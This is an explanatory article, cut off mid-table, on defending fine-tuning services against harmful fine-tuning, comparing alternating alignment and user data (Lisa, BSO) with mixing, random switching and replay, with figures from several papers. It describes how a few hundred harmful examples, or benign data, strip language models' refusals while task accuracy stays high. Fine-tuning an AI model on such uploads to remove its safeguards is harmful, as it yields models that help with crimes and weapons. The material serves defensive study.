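# Alternating Between Alignment Data and User Data During Fine-Tuning

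## How fine-tuning on customer data undoes safety training

Fine-tuning is further training that adapts an existing language model to a particular job, such as sorting support tickets or writing in a firm's house style. Several companies sell it as a service. A customer uploads examples of the job, and the provider trains a private version of a model on them. The original model has normally had safety training, or alignment, which teaches it to refuse requests for help with things like crimes and weapons. Fine-tuning can undo the safety training. A few hundred harmful examples in the customer's data are enough, and on some models harmless examples are enough too.

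In one defence, the provider alternates between its own safety examples and the customer's data during fine-tuning, training on each for a block of steps at a time. The best-known version is Lazy Safety Alignment, which Huang, Hu and colleagues introduced in *Lisa* (2024).

### The service and the threat

Huang and colleagues assume a pipeline with two stages. In the alignment stage, the provider trains a model on alignment data, its own collection of safe answers, including refusals of harmful requests. Their experiments used 10,000 safe examples from BeaverTails, a public dataset of questions and answers labeled for harm. In the user fine-tuning stage, the provider trains the aligned model on user data, the data the customer uploaded, and then hosts the result. The provider runs the alignment stage once but repeats the user fine-tuning stage for every customer, so any extra computation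 in the second stage recurs with every job.

The market for such services has changed since 2024. OpenAI is closing the fine-tuning API that Huang and colleagues gave as their example. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on 7 May 2026, and nobody will be able to start a new job from 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will still run until OpenAI retires their base models. Google still offers fine-tuning for its own Gemini models (Google Cloud, *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*) and for open models such as Llama 3.1 (Google Cloud, *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models*). Together AI advertises the same service for open models such as Qwen, GLM and Kimi (*Together Post-Training*), and Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes an API for training models on one's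 own data.

Together AI and Thinking Machines Lab both let the customer write the training loop, the code that decides which examples come next and what the training rewards. Alternation is a defence that changes this loop, so it only works if the provider runs the loop, as Google does when a customer submits a job and waits.

Both stages of the pipeline use supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Each example pairs a prompt with a desired answer, and training adjusts the weights so that the model gives that answer a higher probability, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The loss for a token is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the correct token, so the loss approaches zero as the model becomes certain. This procedure does not depend on whether the answer is harmful, so training adjusts the weights in the same way for an example that explains how to steal a car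 as for one that labels a film review.

Adjusting all seven billion weights of a model for every customer would be expensive, so services and researchers often use LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, so that the layer computes with $W + BA$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a common size in Llama2-7B, a LoRA of rank 8 has 65,536 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. Google Cloud recommends LoRA because it is cheaper and needs less data, and full fine-tuning because it can produce higher quality. Huang and colleagues trained one LoRA for alignment, merged it into the model, and then trained a second one of rank 8 on the user data. All the damage in their experiments happened through LoRA, so training so few numbers is not a safeguard in itself.

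In the threat model, a share $p$ of the user data, called the harmful ratio, consists of harmful examples, and the rest is ordinary data for the customer's task. The customer may be an attacker or may just not have cleaned the data. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) state that the provider controls the alignment and the fine-tuning procedure, but not the data the customer uploads.

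Huang and colleagues also assume that the provider cannot easily separate the harmful examples from the rest. Existing filters let some through. The BeaverTails moderation model, a classifier that flags harmful answers, misses 7.71% of harmful data. If 500 examples in an upload of 5,000 were harmful, it would miss about 39.

### Harmful score and fine-tuning accuracy

Huang and colleagues evaluate a model after fine-tuning with two numbers. One is the harmful score, the percentage of the model's answers to 1,000 harmful prompts that the moderation model flags as unsafe, so lower is better. The prompts come from the test portion of BeaverTails, which the model had not seen in training.

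Fine-tuning accuracy measures how well the model performs the customer's task. For SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, it is the share of 872 test sentences that the model correctly labels positive or negative. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it is the share of 1,000 problems for which the model's final answer is correct.

The harmful score is measured on 1,000 prompts, so a score near 50 has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and a gap of a point or two between methods means little. The aligned Llama2-7B already scored 33.9 before any fine-tuning on user data, so the baseline is not zero. This model was built from the raw version of Llama 2, not Meta's chat version, and its safety training was fairly light, at 10,000 examples.

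The score also measures flagged content, not refusals, so a garbled answer counts as safe. This may explain why a Llama2-7B that had skipped the alignment stage scored 24.1 after fine-tuning on clean SST-2 data, better (lower) than the aligned model's 34.6. An unaligned model fine-tuned on one-word labels probably gives answers with little to flag, though this is a guess. When 5% of the fine-tuning data was harmful, its score rose to 54.9.

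### What 5% harmful data does

In its opening experiment, *Lisa* fine-tuned the aligned Llama2-7B on SST-2 mixed with varying shares of harmful BeaverTails examples. The table gives the results for ordinary fine-tuning on 5,000 examples with no defence, including some higher harmful shares that Huang and colleagues tested later.

| Harmful ratio | Harmful score | Fine-tuning accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
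| 0% | 34.6 | 95.30 |
| 5% | 49.1 | 95.30 |
| 10% | 51.6 | 94.95 |
| 20% | 52.5 | 95.76 |
| 30% | 53.6 | 95.30 |
| 50% | 52.2 | 90.94 |
| 90% | 53.2 | 89.68 |
| 100% | 52.6 | 20.87 |

The 250 examples that make up 5% of the data raised the harmful score by about 15 points, from 33.9 before fine-tuning to 49.1. Increasing the share to 30% added only another 4.5 points.

Huang and colleagues also tracked the loss on the alignment data. It was almost zero at the end of the alignment stage, then rose during fine-tuning, and it rose more when the upload contained more harmful data. They think the harmful examples made the model forget what it had learned from the alignment data. Alssum and colleagues give the same explanation and link it to catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose an old task while learning a new one. They add that harmful examples also directly contradict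 what the alignment data taught.

A provider that checks only the customer's task will see a successful job even when some of the upload is harmful. Accuracy was 95.30% with both clean data and 5% harmful data. Between 0% and 30% harmful data, it varied by 0.8 points, or seven test sentences, and the model with 20% had the highest accuracy. The test consists of film reviews, and an upload with 250 harmful examples still contains 4,750 reviews, which is plenty for learning to choose between two labels. Accuracy fell slightly only when half the upload was harmful, and collapsed only when the upload contained no reviews.

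So the provider needs a separate safety test. *Lost in Refusal* (2026) advises running one before releasing a model, even one fine-tuned on benign data, in every language the model will support. It also advises scoring answers to harmless prompts with the same moderation classifier, because fine-tuning can change how the classifier scores a model's answers.

The problem persists in open models newer than Llama 2. In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 5,000 examples from AG News, where the task is to sort news stories by topic. They then gave the model harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark and had another model judge the answers. The original model gave unsafe answers to 1.6% of the requests. That rate was 1.3% after fine-tuning on clean data, 73.2% when 5% of the data was harmful, and 83.7% when 10% was harmful. Accuracy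 on the news task stayed between 89.9% and 91.2% throughout.

After fine-tuning on GSM8K with 10% harmful data mixed in, Llama 3.1 8B went from 0.3% to 81.5% on the same benchmark and Gemma 2 9B from zero to 89.5%, while both got slightly better at the mathematics. In *Safety Anchor*, Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on an SST-2 upload of 1,000 examples, 100 of them harmful, and measured a harmful score of 67.8 and an accuracy of 94.6%. The benchmarks and training recipes differ too much for a direct comparison with the Llama 2 figures, but the newer chat models in Wang and colleagues' tests started out far safer, so their scores could worsen by much more.

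### Harmless data can do it too

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the customer's data contains nothing harmful. Researchers have known this since 2023. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent test, described in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models, including Llama 3.1, Qwen3, Gemma 3 and OLMo 2, using only benign data. In 84 of these versions, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 0.7% of harmful requests before fine-tuning, and with 34% to 59% in the LoRA versions where refusal weakened.

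How much fine-tuning weakened refusal depended heavily on the kind of data. Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and helpful answers, weakened refusal in all 21 LoRA versions trained on it, with a median rise in compliance of 22 points. Narrow tasks such as GSM8K and medical exam questions mostly left refusal unchanged, although GSM8K raised compliance in OLMo 2 by 23 to 35 points. Changing only the random seed, with the same model and dataset, could shift results by up to 26 points.

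This fits the clean row of the *Lisa* table, where fine-tuning on SST-2, another narrow task, changed the harmful score by only 0.7. It also means that we can learn little from SST-2 experiments about customers who upload general instruction data. Huang and colleagues tried 100 Alpaca examples that other researchers had identified as especially damaging, and ordinary fine-tuning on them again raised the score by only 0.7. But their model started with a harmful score of 33.9, so it had less safety to lose than a modern chat model.

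Cao and colleagues also complicate the idea that fine-tuned models forget their safety training. On each original model they trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity and separates harmful requests from harmless ones, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the probe worked as well as before in all 138 versions, including those that complied with most harmful requests. At the last token before the answer begins, the versions with weakened refusal kept a median of only 38% of the original separation. So benign fine-tuning preserves the internal distinction between harmful and harmless requests but weakens the link between that distinction and a refusal. This is mildly encouraging for any defence that rehearses refusals.

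*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out that toxicity detectors can filter out openly harmful examples but miss benign ones that erode safety, and that as few as 100 of these benign examples can do serious damage.

The largest model in any of these experiments has 32 billion parameters, so they are weaker evidence about the biggest commercial models.

### Where a defence can act

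Researchers usually sort defences by when they act. Some change the alignment stage, before the customer's data arrives. Vaccine, for example, perturbs the model's internal representations during alignment, so that the model learns to give safe answers even when later training shifts them. Booster simulates harmful fine-tuning and trains the model to resist it. These defences are attractive because the provider applies them only once and every customer's model inherits the protection. But the protection has to hold against data the provider hasn't seen, and Huang and colleagues report that Vaccine's can still fail when the customer's task needs many training steps.

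Other defences repair the model after fine-tuning. Antidote removes the weights it identifies as harmful, without changing the fine-tuning process.

Alternation is one of the defences that act during fine-tuning. *Antibody* (2026) also classifies Lisa this way, and places Vaccine and Booster among the alignment-stage defences. Other defences that act during fine-tuning include VLGuard, which mixes alignment data into the user data, and elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises the model for moving away from its aligned weights. The provider has to run such a defence on every job, which is why Huang and colleagues emphasise keeping the added computation low. But the defence acts while the harmful examples are damaging the model, and because it leaves the alignment stage unchanged, a provider can add it to a model already hardened with Vaccine or a similar method.

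## Running the two-state training loop

Huang and colleagues call the plain version of alternation Bi-State Optimization (BSO). One state is training on alignment data, the other is training on user data, and the provider switches between them throughout the job. The goal is a single set of weights that does well on both:

$$\min_w \; f(w) + h(w)$$

Here $w$ is the set of trainable weights, $f(w)$ is the average loss on the alignment data, and $h(w)$ is the average loss on the user data. Both use the same $-\log p$ loss as ordinary fine-tuning. Because both are averages, the two datasets count equally even if one is much larger.

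Ordinary fine-tuning minimises $h$ alone, so it can reach weights that fit the customer's data but no longer produce refusals. Adding $f$ penalises such weights. The two losses hardly conflict on film reviews, since nothing in the alignment data trains the model to mislabel a review. They do conflict on harmful requests, where the alignment data trains the model to refuse and the harmful part of the user data trains it to answer. So we should expect BSO to have little effect on the customer's task and to reach some compromise on harmful requests.

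### The loop

```
start from the aligned model, with a new LoRA adapter
repeat for T cycles:
    repeat K1 times:
        draw a batch of alignment data
        update the adapter to reduce the loss on that batch
    repeat K2 times:
        draw a batch of user data
        update the adapter to reduce the loss on that batch
deploy the model with the adapter
```

An adapter is the pair of small LoRA matrices, and a batch is the few examples used in one training step. In each step, the trainer computes the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and an optimiser then moves the weights roughly the opposite way. The two inner loops differ only in which dataset supplies the batch.

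No step in this loop computes $f + h$, so it isn't obvious that the loop minimises the sum. Suppose that the optimiser is plain gradient descent with step size $\eta$, and that the blocks are short enough for the gradients to stay about the same within a cycle. Then $K_1$ steps on alignment data move the weights by about $-\eta K_1 \nabla f$, and $K_2$ steps on user data move them by about $-\eta K_2 \nabla h$. The whole cycle moves them by

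$$-\eta \,(K_1 \nabla f + K_2 \nabla h).$$

If $K_1 = K_2$, this is a step downhill on $f + h$. If the blocks differ in length, the longer one gets more weight, which is a problem when the user block is longer.

The approximation gets worse as the blocks get longer, because the gradients change during each block and the model ends it fitted more closely to the data it has just trained on. This affects the customer's final model because every cycle ends with user data. Huang, Hu and colleagues specify the same order for Lisa in their 2024 preprint, *Lazy Safety Alignment for Large Language Models against Harmful Fine-tuning*, and deploy the weights from the end of the last user block. A provider could finish on an alignment block instead, perhaps with some loss of accuracy.

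Alternation takes little programming. *Vaccine* (Huang, Hu and Liu, 2024), an earlier defence, uses a custom trainer built on the standard one from Hugging Face, a widely used library for training language models, and a provider can implement alternation in the same way. *SafeTuneBed* (Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla, 2025), a toolkit for comparing defences, wraps Lisa in a trainer that runs with a single call, like any other fine-tuning method.

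### What the provider needs

The provider needs control of the training loop, an aligned model, and a stock of alignment data that it can use in every job. The table lists what Huang and colleagues used.

| Ingredient | Choice in the *Lisa* experiments |
|---|---|
| Alignment data | 10,000 safe BeaverTails examples |
| User data | 5,000 examples, 10% of them harmful by default |
| Starting point | Llama2-7B plus a merged alignment adapter |
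| Trainable weights | a new LoRA adapter of rank 8 |
| Optimiser | AdamW, learning rate 0.00001 |
| Batch size | 5 |
| Length of training | 20 epochs for SST-2 and AG News, 50 for GSM8K |

The learning rate sets the size of each step, and an epoch is one pass through the user data.

Huang and colleagues reused the examples from the alignment stage, so during fine-tuning the model trains again on answers it has already learned. This is easy for a company that aligned its own model, but developers rarely publish all of their safety data, so a company that hosts someone else's open model would often have to find or write a substitute. The *Lisa* experiments don't show how well a substitute would work.

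Huang and colleagues trained the alignment adapter for 30 epochs (60,000 steps) at a learning rate of 0.001 before merging it. Fine-tuning then updates only a new adapter, which is trained in both states. With the usual LoRA initialisation, one of the new adapter's two matrices starts at zero, so fine-tuning starts from exactly the aligned model. The provider can keep one frozen aligned model for all customers and store a small adapter for each.

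The learning rate in fine-tuning is a hundredth of the rate in the alignment stage, so the alignment blocks are a much gentler rehearsal of the original safety training.

Huang and colleagues also put both datasets into the same template, with an instruction, an optional input and a response. For SST-2, the instruction asks the model to judge the sentiment of a sentence and reply only "positive" or "negative". If the alignment examples had their own format, the model might learn to refuse only in that format, so a provider should probably use a shared template too.

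### Counting the steps

With 5,000 user examples and a batch size of 5, an epoch takes 1,000 steps, and 20 epochs take 20,000. Huang and colleagues' default split is 100/900, or 100 steps on alignment data followed by 900 on user data. If the total stays at 20,000 steps, the job runs 20 of these cycles, with 2,000 alignment steps and 18,000 user steps. The model then makes about one pass through the alignment data, training on 10,000 examples, and about 18 passes through the user data instead of 20. With a 500/500 split, each dataset gets 10,000 steps, which is about five passes through the alignment data and ten through the user data.

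The total may not be fixed, though. If the alignment steps are added to the 20,000 user steps, a 100/900 job would take about 22,200 steps and a 500/500 job 40,000. Huang and colleagues describe the drift in BSO "even after 20000 steps of training", which fits a fixed total. But they also write that a 500/500 split requires more computation, which makes more sense if the alignment steps are extra. I think a fixed total is somewhat more likely, but anyone reproducing the results should set the number explicitly.

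 A provider can avoid the ambiguity by choosing the number of cycles directly.

Short jobs need shorter blocks. A customer who uploads 1,000 examples and asks for three epochs gets only 600 steps at this batch size. With a 100/900 split, the job would spend 100 steps on alignment data that the model has already learned and the remaining 500 on user data. It would never return to the alignment data, so it would be ordinary fine-tuning with a warm-up.

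A provider also has to decide how to handle the optimiser when switching datasets. AdamW keeps a running average of recent gradients, which sets the direction of each step, and a running average of their squares, which scales the step down where gradients have been large. Huang and colleagues' algorithm uses the same optimiser for every step and never resets it, so both averages carry over from one dataset to the other.

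With AdamW's usual settings, the update direction adjusts quickly after a switch between datasets. After 22 steps, the old dataset contributes less than 10% of the gradient average that sets the direction. The scaling adjusts far more slowly because it depends on a longer-running average of squared gradients. Gradients from before the switch still hold about 90% of the weight in that average after a 100-step alignment block, and about 61% after 500 steps. If the user data produces larger gradients than the alignment data, which is likely when the model already knows the alignment data, these older gradients make the alignment steps smaller than they would be with a fresh optimiser. Resetting AdamW at each switch would remove this effect but make the first steps of every block noisier. Huang and colleagues do not compare the two options.

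### Results with equal blocks

Huang and colleagues first tested BSO with 500 steps in each block, on Llama2-7B and SST-2.

| Harmful ratio | Harmful score, SFT | Harmful score, BSO | Accuracy, SFT (%) | Accuracy, BSO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 34.6 | 34.4 | 95.30 | 95.76 |
| 5% | 49.1 | 41.7 | 95.30 | 96.33 |
| 10% | 51.6 | 46.0 | 94.95 | 96.44 |
| 20% | 52.5 | 49.0 | 95.76 | 95.99 |
| 30% | 53.6 | 50.2 | 95.30 | 95.53 |
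| 40% | 52.8 | 50.7 | 95.64 | 95.41 |

BSO had a lower harmful score than ordinary fine-tuning at every ratio of harmful data, but its advantage shrank quickly as the ratio rose. With 5% harmful data, ordinary fine-tuning raised the aligned model's harmful score of 33.9 by 15.2 points and BSO raised it by 7.8, so alternation prevented about half of the increase. It prevented about a third at 10%, and only a ninth at 40%.

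The figures in the paper's text don't match those in its table. In the text, the harmful score is up to 4.2 points lower than with ordinary fine-tuning, and accuracy is up to 0.69 points lower. In the table, the largest reduction in harmful score is 7.4 points, and accuracy fell at only one harmful ratio, by 0.23 points. The preprint has the same mismatch. The figures in the text may come from an older run. The table is the better guide because it has a figure for every condition.

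The difference between two harmful scores has a standard error of about 2.2 points, if we treat the two sets of answers as independent. The gaps at 5% and 10% harmful data are much larger than that. The gaps at 20% and above are not convincing individually, although they are all in the same direction. BSO's biggest accuracy gain was 1.49 points, or 13 of the 872 test sentences, which is too small to claim that alternation improves the customer's task, though alternation didn't noticeably hurt accuracy.

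The alignment steps seem to lower the harmful score by more than just taking time away from training on harmful data. If the total number of steps is fixed, a 500/500 split halves the training on user data, and so halves the model's exposure to harmful examples, which could lower the score by itself. We can check this roughly against another of Huang and colleagues' experiments, in which they ran ordinary fine-tuning on a smaller upload of 2,000 examples, 10% of them harmful. Over 20 epochs, that model trained on harmful examples 4,000 times, counting repeats, and ended with a harmful score of 51.0. The BSO model with 10% harmful data would have trained on harmful examples about 5,000 times, but it scored 46.0.

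### Training on the harmful examples anyway

BSO trains on all the user data without checking whether each example is harmful, and relies on the alignment steps to counteract what the model learns from the harmful ones.

The loop has an advantage over filtering because it never tries to separate harmful examples from the rest, so it can't misclassify them. A filter might flag legitimate material uploaded by a hospital or a security firm, but BSO would train on all of it.

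The disadvantage is that the model learns from the harmful data, and the alignment steps counteract this surprisingly little. With equal blocks and 5% harmful data, the model trains on 20 alignment examples for every harmful one, yet the harmful score still rose by 7.8 points. With 40% harmful data, alignment examples outnumber harmful ones by 2.5 to 1, but BSO did barely better than no defence.

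The loss probably explains part of this. When the model already gives the correct token a probability near 1, the gradient for that token is close to zero. The alignment loss was almost zero at the start of fine-tuning, so the alignment examples changed the model little until the user data had begun to damage it. The harmful examples contradicted what the model had learned, so they produced large gradients from the start. Alignment steps therefore repair damage after it happens, and no alignment block follows the last user block to repair the damage it causes.

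The repair also depends on what the alignment data covers. Huang and colleagues drew the alignment examples, the harmful examples and the test prompts from BeaverTails, so the alignment steps trained the model to refuse much the same kinds of request that the harmful data trained it to answer. A real customer's harmful data could cover a topic missing from the provider's alignment examples, and BSO would probably protect the model less well there.

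## Blocks, mixing or random draws

BSO trains on each dataset in long blocks. A provider could instead finish one dataset before starting the other, shuffle both into the same batches, pick a dataset at random before every step, or pick the dataset on which the model is currently doing worse. For a given share of alignment data, long blocks, shuffled batches and random picks all optimize, on average, roughly the same weighted sum of the two losses. They differ mainly in how long the model trains on user data between alignment examples.

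The table gives rough figures for a 20,000-step job with a batch size of five, where a tenth of the training examples are alignment data.

| Schedule | Average run of steps without alignment data | Longest run |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment data first, then user data | 18,000 | 18,000 |
| BSO with a 100/900 split | 900 | 900 |
| Random pick before each step | 9 | about 75 |
| Shuffled into the same batches | 1.4 | about 17 |

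A schedule that depends on the current losses has no fixed figure.

### One phase after the other

Ordinary fine-tuning of an aligned model is already a sequence, with alignment data first and user data second. A provider can add a repair phase afterwards. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, removed the safety training from chat models and then tried to restore it. Preference training usually recovered the most safety, but it made the models somewhat less capable.

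*Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (Zong, Bohdal and colleagues, 2024) proposed both a repair phase and mixing for models that take images as well as text. Its training set, VLGuard, has 2,000 images and about 3,000 instruction-answer pairs. Each harmless image comes with one safe instruction and one unsafe one, so the model can't tell from the image alone whether to refuse. The repair phase also includes some ordinary helpful examples, because training only on VLGuard can make a model refuse too much.

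### Mixing safety examples into the user data

Zong and colleagues make the mixed version by adding VLGuard to the data that developers already use to teach a model about images. Huang and colleagues later used this kind of mixing as a baseline for Lisa.

LLaVA-v1.5-7B, an image-and-text model, complied with 26.5% of the unsafe prompts in the XSTest benchmark, compared with 9.5% for the text model it was built on. Zong and colleagues removed the training examples that a safety classifier flagged as harmful and retrained the model, but it still complied with 22.5% of the prompts.

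Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) did the same kind of mixing with text in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, and later papers call their method SafeInstruct. They took 2,000 hostile questions from a public dataset, had GPT-3.5 write safe answers, and checked the answers by hand. They then added between 100 and 2,000 of these examples to 20,000 general instructions from Alpaca and fine-tuned LLaMA and Falcon models on the combined data. Adding about 3% safety examples made the models substantially safer without lowering their scores on standard benchmarks much. With too many safety examples, the models began to refuse harmless questions that sounded dangerous, such as how to kill weeds.

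Mixing is more likely to put a safety example in every batch when the batches are large. Bianchi and colleagues used batches of 128, so if 500 of the examples are safety examples, about 96% of batches contain at least one. With 250 safety examples mixed into 5,000 user examples and batches of five, about 78% of batches contain none. A provider that wants alignment data in every batch has to reserve places for it.

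### Why training in sequence can fail

*Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning* (Fernando, Shen and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed comparison of schedules. It combines supervised fine-tuning with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one that people preferred and one they rejected. DPO makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, using a frozen copy of the model as a reference.

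They judge a model by a weighted loss,

$$\lambda f_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) + (1-\lambda) f_{\text{SFT}}(\theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the preference data counts. The gap is the difference between this loss and the lowest value it could have. A model with a gap of zero is the best possible compromise for that $\lambda$.

Their first theorem is a lower bound. There are datasets for which training in sequence leaves a gap above some fixed constant, however long both phases run. The proof uses a model with a single weight and these two losses (slightly simplified here):

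$$f_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = \log(1 + e^{5+\theta/2}), \qquad f_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = \log(1 + e^{-\theta/2}).$$

Lowering $\theta$ reduces the DPO loss but raises the supervised loss. With equal weights, the sum of the two losses is lowest at $\theta = -5$. A long DPO phase pushes $\theta$ below $-10$, where the DPO gradient shrinks. The supervised phase then raises $\theta$ with a gradient that stays close to full strength until $\theta$ reaches zero and weakens after that. If the phases are equally long, $\theta$ ends at zero or above, where the gap is at least 0.25.

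The theorem is stated for every $\lambda$ strictly between 0 and 1, but the proof covers only $\lambda = 0.5$. The result seems to extend to the other values, because in this example the final $\theta$ keeps growing as the phases get longer, and so moves away from the best compromise for any $\lambda$.

The theorem shows that such datasets exist, not that all datasets behave this way. If two datasets agree, training on them in sequence may do no damage. Refusals and harmful answers directly contradict each other, so I would expect damage from a poisoned upload.

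The same example shows why block length matters. Near $\theta = -5$ the two losses have equal and opposite gradients, so a block of $K$ steps moves $\theta$ a distance roughly proportional to $K$, and the next block moves it back. Training that ends on a supervised block therefore stops about half that distance past the best compromise, and halving the block length halves this error.

### ALRIGHT: a random pick at each step

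Fernando and colleagues propose two alternatives to training in sequence. The simpler one, ALRIGHT, picks the DPO objective with probability $\lambda$ before each step, and the supervised objective otherwise. It then takes an ordinary training step on a batch from that objective's dataset.

The average step follows $\lambda \nabla f_{\text{DPO}} + (1-\lambda)\nabla f_{\text{SFT}}$, which is exactly the gradient of the weighted loss. ALRIGHT is therefore a noisy version of training on both objectives at once, and the standard analysis of noisy gradient descent applies. With $T$ steps and a step size of $\alpha_0/\sqrt{T}$, the expected gap at the end is at most

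$$\frac{\lVert\theta_1 - \theta^*\rVert^2}{2\alpha_0\sqrt{T}} + \frac{\alpha_0 M^2\,(2+\log(T-1))}{2\sqrt{T}}.$$

Here $\theta_1$ is the starting point, $\theta^*$ is the best compromise, and $M$ limits the size of the gradients. (The printed theorem has $\alpha_0$ on top in the first term. This looks like a slip and doesn't affect the rate.)

The first term comes from the distance between the starting point and the best compromise, and the second comes from the noise in individual steps. In the proof, each step brings the weights closer to $\theta^*$ on average, apart from an error due to noise, and it makes more progress when the gap is large. Adding up all the steps gives a bound on the average gap over the run. Extending the guarantee to the final weights, which are the ones a provider deploys, adds the logarithm.

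The gap therefore shrinks like $\log T/\sqrt{T}$, which is slow. Going from 5,000 steps to 20,000 reduces this quantity by only about 40%.

The theorem assumes a softmax model with fixed features. The probability of an answer is proportional to $e^{\theta^\top\phi}$, where $\phi$ is a fixed list of numbers describing the prompt and answer. A language model fits this description if training changes only its output layer. Both losses are then convex, so training can't get stuck at a point that is only locally best. The theorem doesn't cover LoRA on the attention layers, for which Fernando and colleagues rely on experiments.

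### MAXRIGHT: a choice driven by the losses

MAXRIGHT uses the current losses to choose the objective. At each step, the trainer computes both losses on fresh batches and compares

$$\lambda\,(f_{\text{DPO}} - f^*_{\text{DPO}}) \quad\text{with}\quad (1-\lambda)\,(f_{\text{SFT}} - f^*_{\text{SFT}}),$$

where $f^*$ is the lowest loss the model can reach on that objective alone. It then trains on the objective with the larger value. Fernando and colleagues prove no convergence theorem for MAXRIGHT.

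MAXRIGHT would train on user data until the alignment loss rose, then switch to alignment data. This rule is attractive for safety because it would not waste steps on alignment data the model already fits.

The difficulty is finding $f^*$. Fernando and colleagues estimate it by training on each objective separately, and note that the values can be reused for every $\lambda$. But a fine-tuning service receives a new dataset with every job, so it would have to run ordinary fine-tuning on each upload first, which could nearly double the compute. If the upload contained harmful examples, $f^*$ would also be the loss of a model that had learned them.

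To save time and memory, one version computes and compares both losses only every $k$ steps. Between comparisons, it updates the recorded loss only for the objective it is training, so the other recorded loss goes out of date. The main experiments used $k = 10$. With $k = 1{,}000$, training on Pythia-1B, a small language model, swung widely between the two objectives and ended far from a good compromise. The outdated loss probably explains this, since the trainer can't adjust to a rise in that loss until the next comparison.

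### Results and the cost of mixing

Fernando and colleagues trained Llama3-8B with LoRA, using human preference data for DPO, and Alpaca prompts with GPT-4 answers for supervised fine-tuning. In the sequential run, they did supervised fine-tuning before DPO. For the win rate, GPT-4 Turbo compared each model's answers with the preferred answers in the preference dataset. MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.

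| Method | Win rate, λ = 0.25 (%) | Win rate, λ = 0.5 (%) | Win rate, λ = 0.75 (%) | MMLU, λ = 0.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In sequence | 57.19 | 65.62 | 59.38 | 72.80 |
| Both objectives in every step | 81.88 | 84.22 | 88.42 | 73.40 |
| ALRIGHT | 88.28 | 85.78 | 87.34 | 72.65 |
| MAXRIGHT | 86.56 | 86.09 | 83.75 | 73.42 |

Training in sequence had a much lower win rate at every setting. The other three methods had similar win rates, and their order changed with $\lambda$, so the table doesn't show that alternating is better than mixing. MMLU scores differed little between the methods, and at $\lambda = 0.5$ training in sequence scored slightly higher than ALRIGHT.

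The sequence did worst on preference prompts when it ended with preference training. I suspect that DPO erased the fuller answering style the model had learned from GPT-4. One sequentially trained model, when asked what goes in a tackle box, began its answer with "Lures for fish. And stuff."

Mixing the two objectives on Pythia-1B increased the running time by more than 50% and GPU utilisation by more than 35% compared with training in sequence. On Llama3-8B, the running time rose by up to 58%. DPO and supervised fine-tuning use different losses and data formats, so a mixed step has to hold the calculations for both in memory. ALRIGHT handles one objective at a time and took about as long as training in sequence.

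Most of this overhead disappears if the provider's alignment data consists of prompts and safe answers, because both datasets then use the same loss and mixing only requires adding rows to the training file. The remaining overhead is the time spent training on those rows. Alternation has much less overhead than mixing only if the provider wants to rehearse alignment with a different objective, such as DPO.

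### Switching more often instead of adding a penalty

BSO's long blocks let the weights drift (move far between dataset switches). Lisa keeps the long blocks and adds a proximal term, which penalizes that movement. ALRIGHT converges without this penalty, at least in the softmax model, so frequent switching is an alternative way to limit drift.

The provider could easily try random draws by replacing BSO's two inner loops with a random choice of dataset at each step, picking alignment data with probability 0.1 to match a 100/900 split. Training would then end, on average, nine user steps after the last alignment step instead of 900. AdamW's running averages would also contain gradients from both datasets, so each update would be closer to a step on the weighted loss.

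The experiments with ALRIGHT and MAXRIGHT measured preference and task quality, not resistance to harmful user data. Fernando and colleagues wanted the model to learn both datasets, whereas a provider with a poisoned upload doesn't want it to learn the harmful examples. The weighted loss includes the loss on those examples, so even a method that converges perfectly partly fits them. Frequent switching can stop the model from moving too far towards the user data at the end of a block, but it doesn't remove the harmful examples from the weighted loss. The provider can reduce their weight by choosing alignment data more often, but this leaves fewer steps for the customer's task.

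### Replay methods from continual learning

Continual learning is the study of how models learn one task after another. Researchers in the field have long used replay, which means training on stored examples of old tasks to prevent forgetting. Alssum and colleagues tested several replay methods, treating safety as the old task and the customer's task as the new one.

They aligned Llama2-7B on 10,000 examples from WildJailbreak, half of them harmful requests with refusals and half harmless requests that look suspicious. They then fine-tuned it for three epochs on GSM8K, SST-2 or Python programming, adding safety examples equal to 5% of the task data. They measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get an unsafe answer, averaged over three benchmarks.

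The most reliable method was Dark Experience Replay (DER). Before fine-tuning, DER stores safety prompts along with the aligned model's logits, the raw scores it gives to every possible next token. During fine-tuning it minimises

$$h(w) + \gamma\,\lVert \ell_w(x) - z\rVert^2,$$

where $h(w)$ is the loss on user data, $\ell_w(x)$ are the current logits for a stored prompt, $z$ are the stored ones, and $\gamma$ sets the weight of the second term. DER therefore teaches the model to keep its old behaviour on these prompts, whereas BSO trains it again on written answers.

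With clean GSM8K data, the attack success rate was 66.0% after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.5% with DER. The next table shows the results for 10% harmful data, with task accuracy in brackets.

| Method | GSM8K | SST-2 | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
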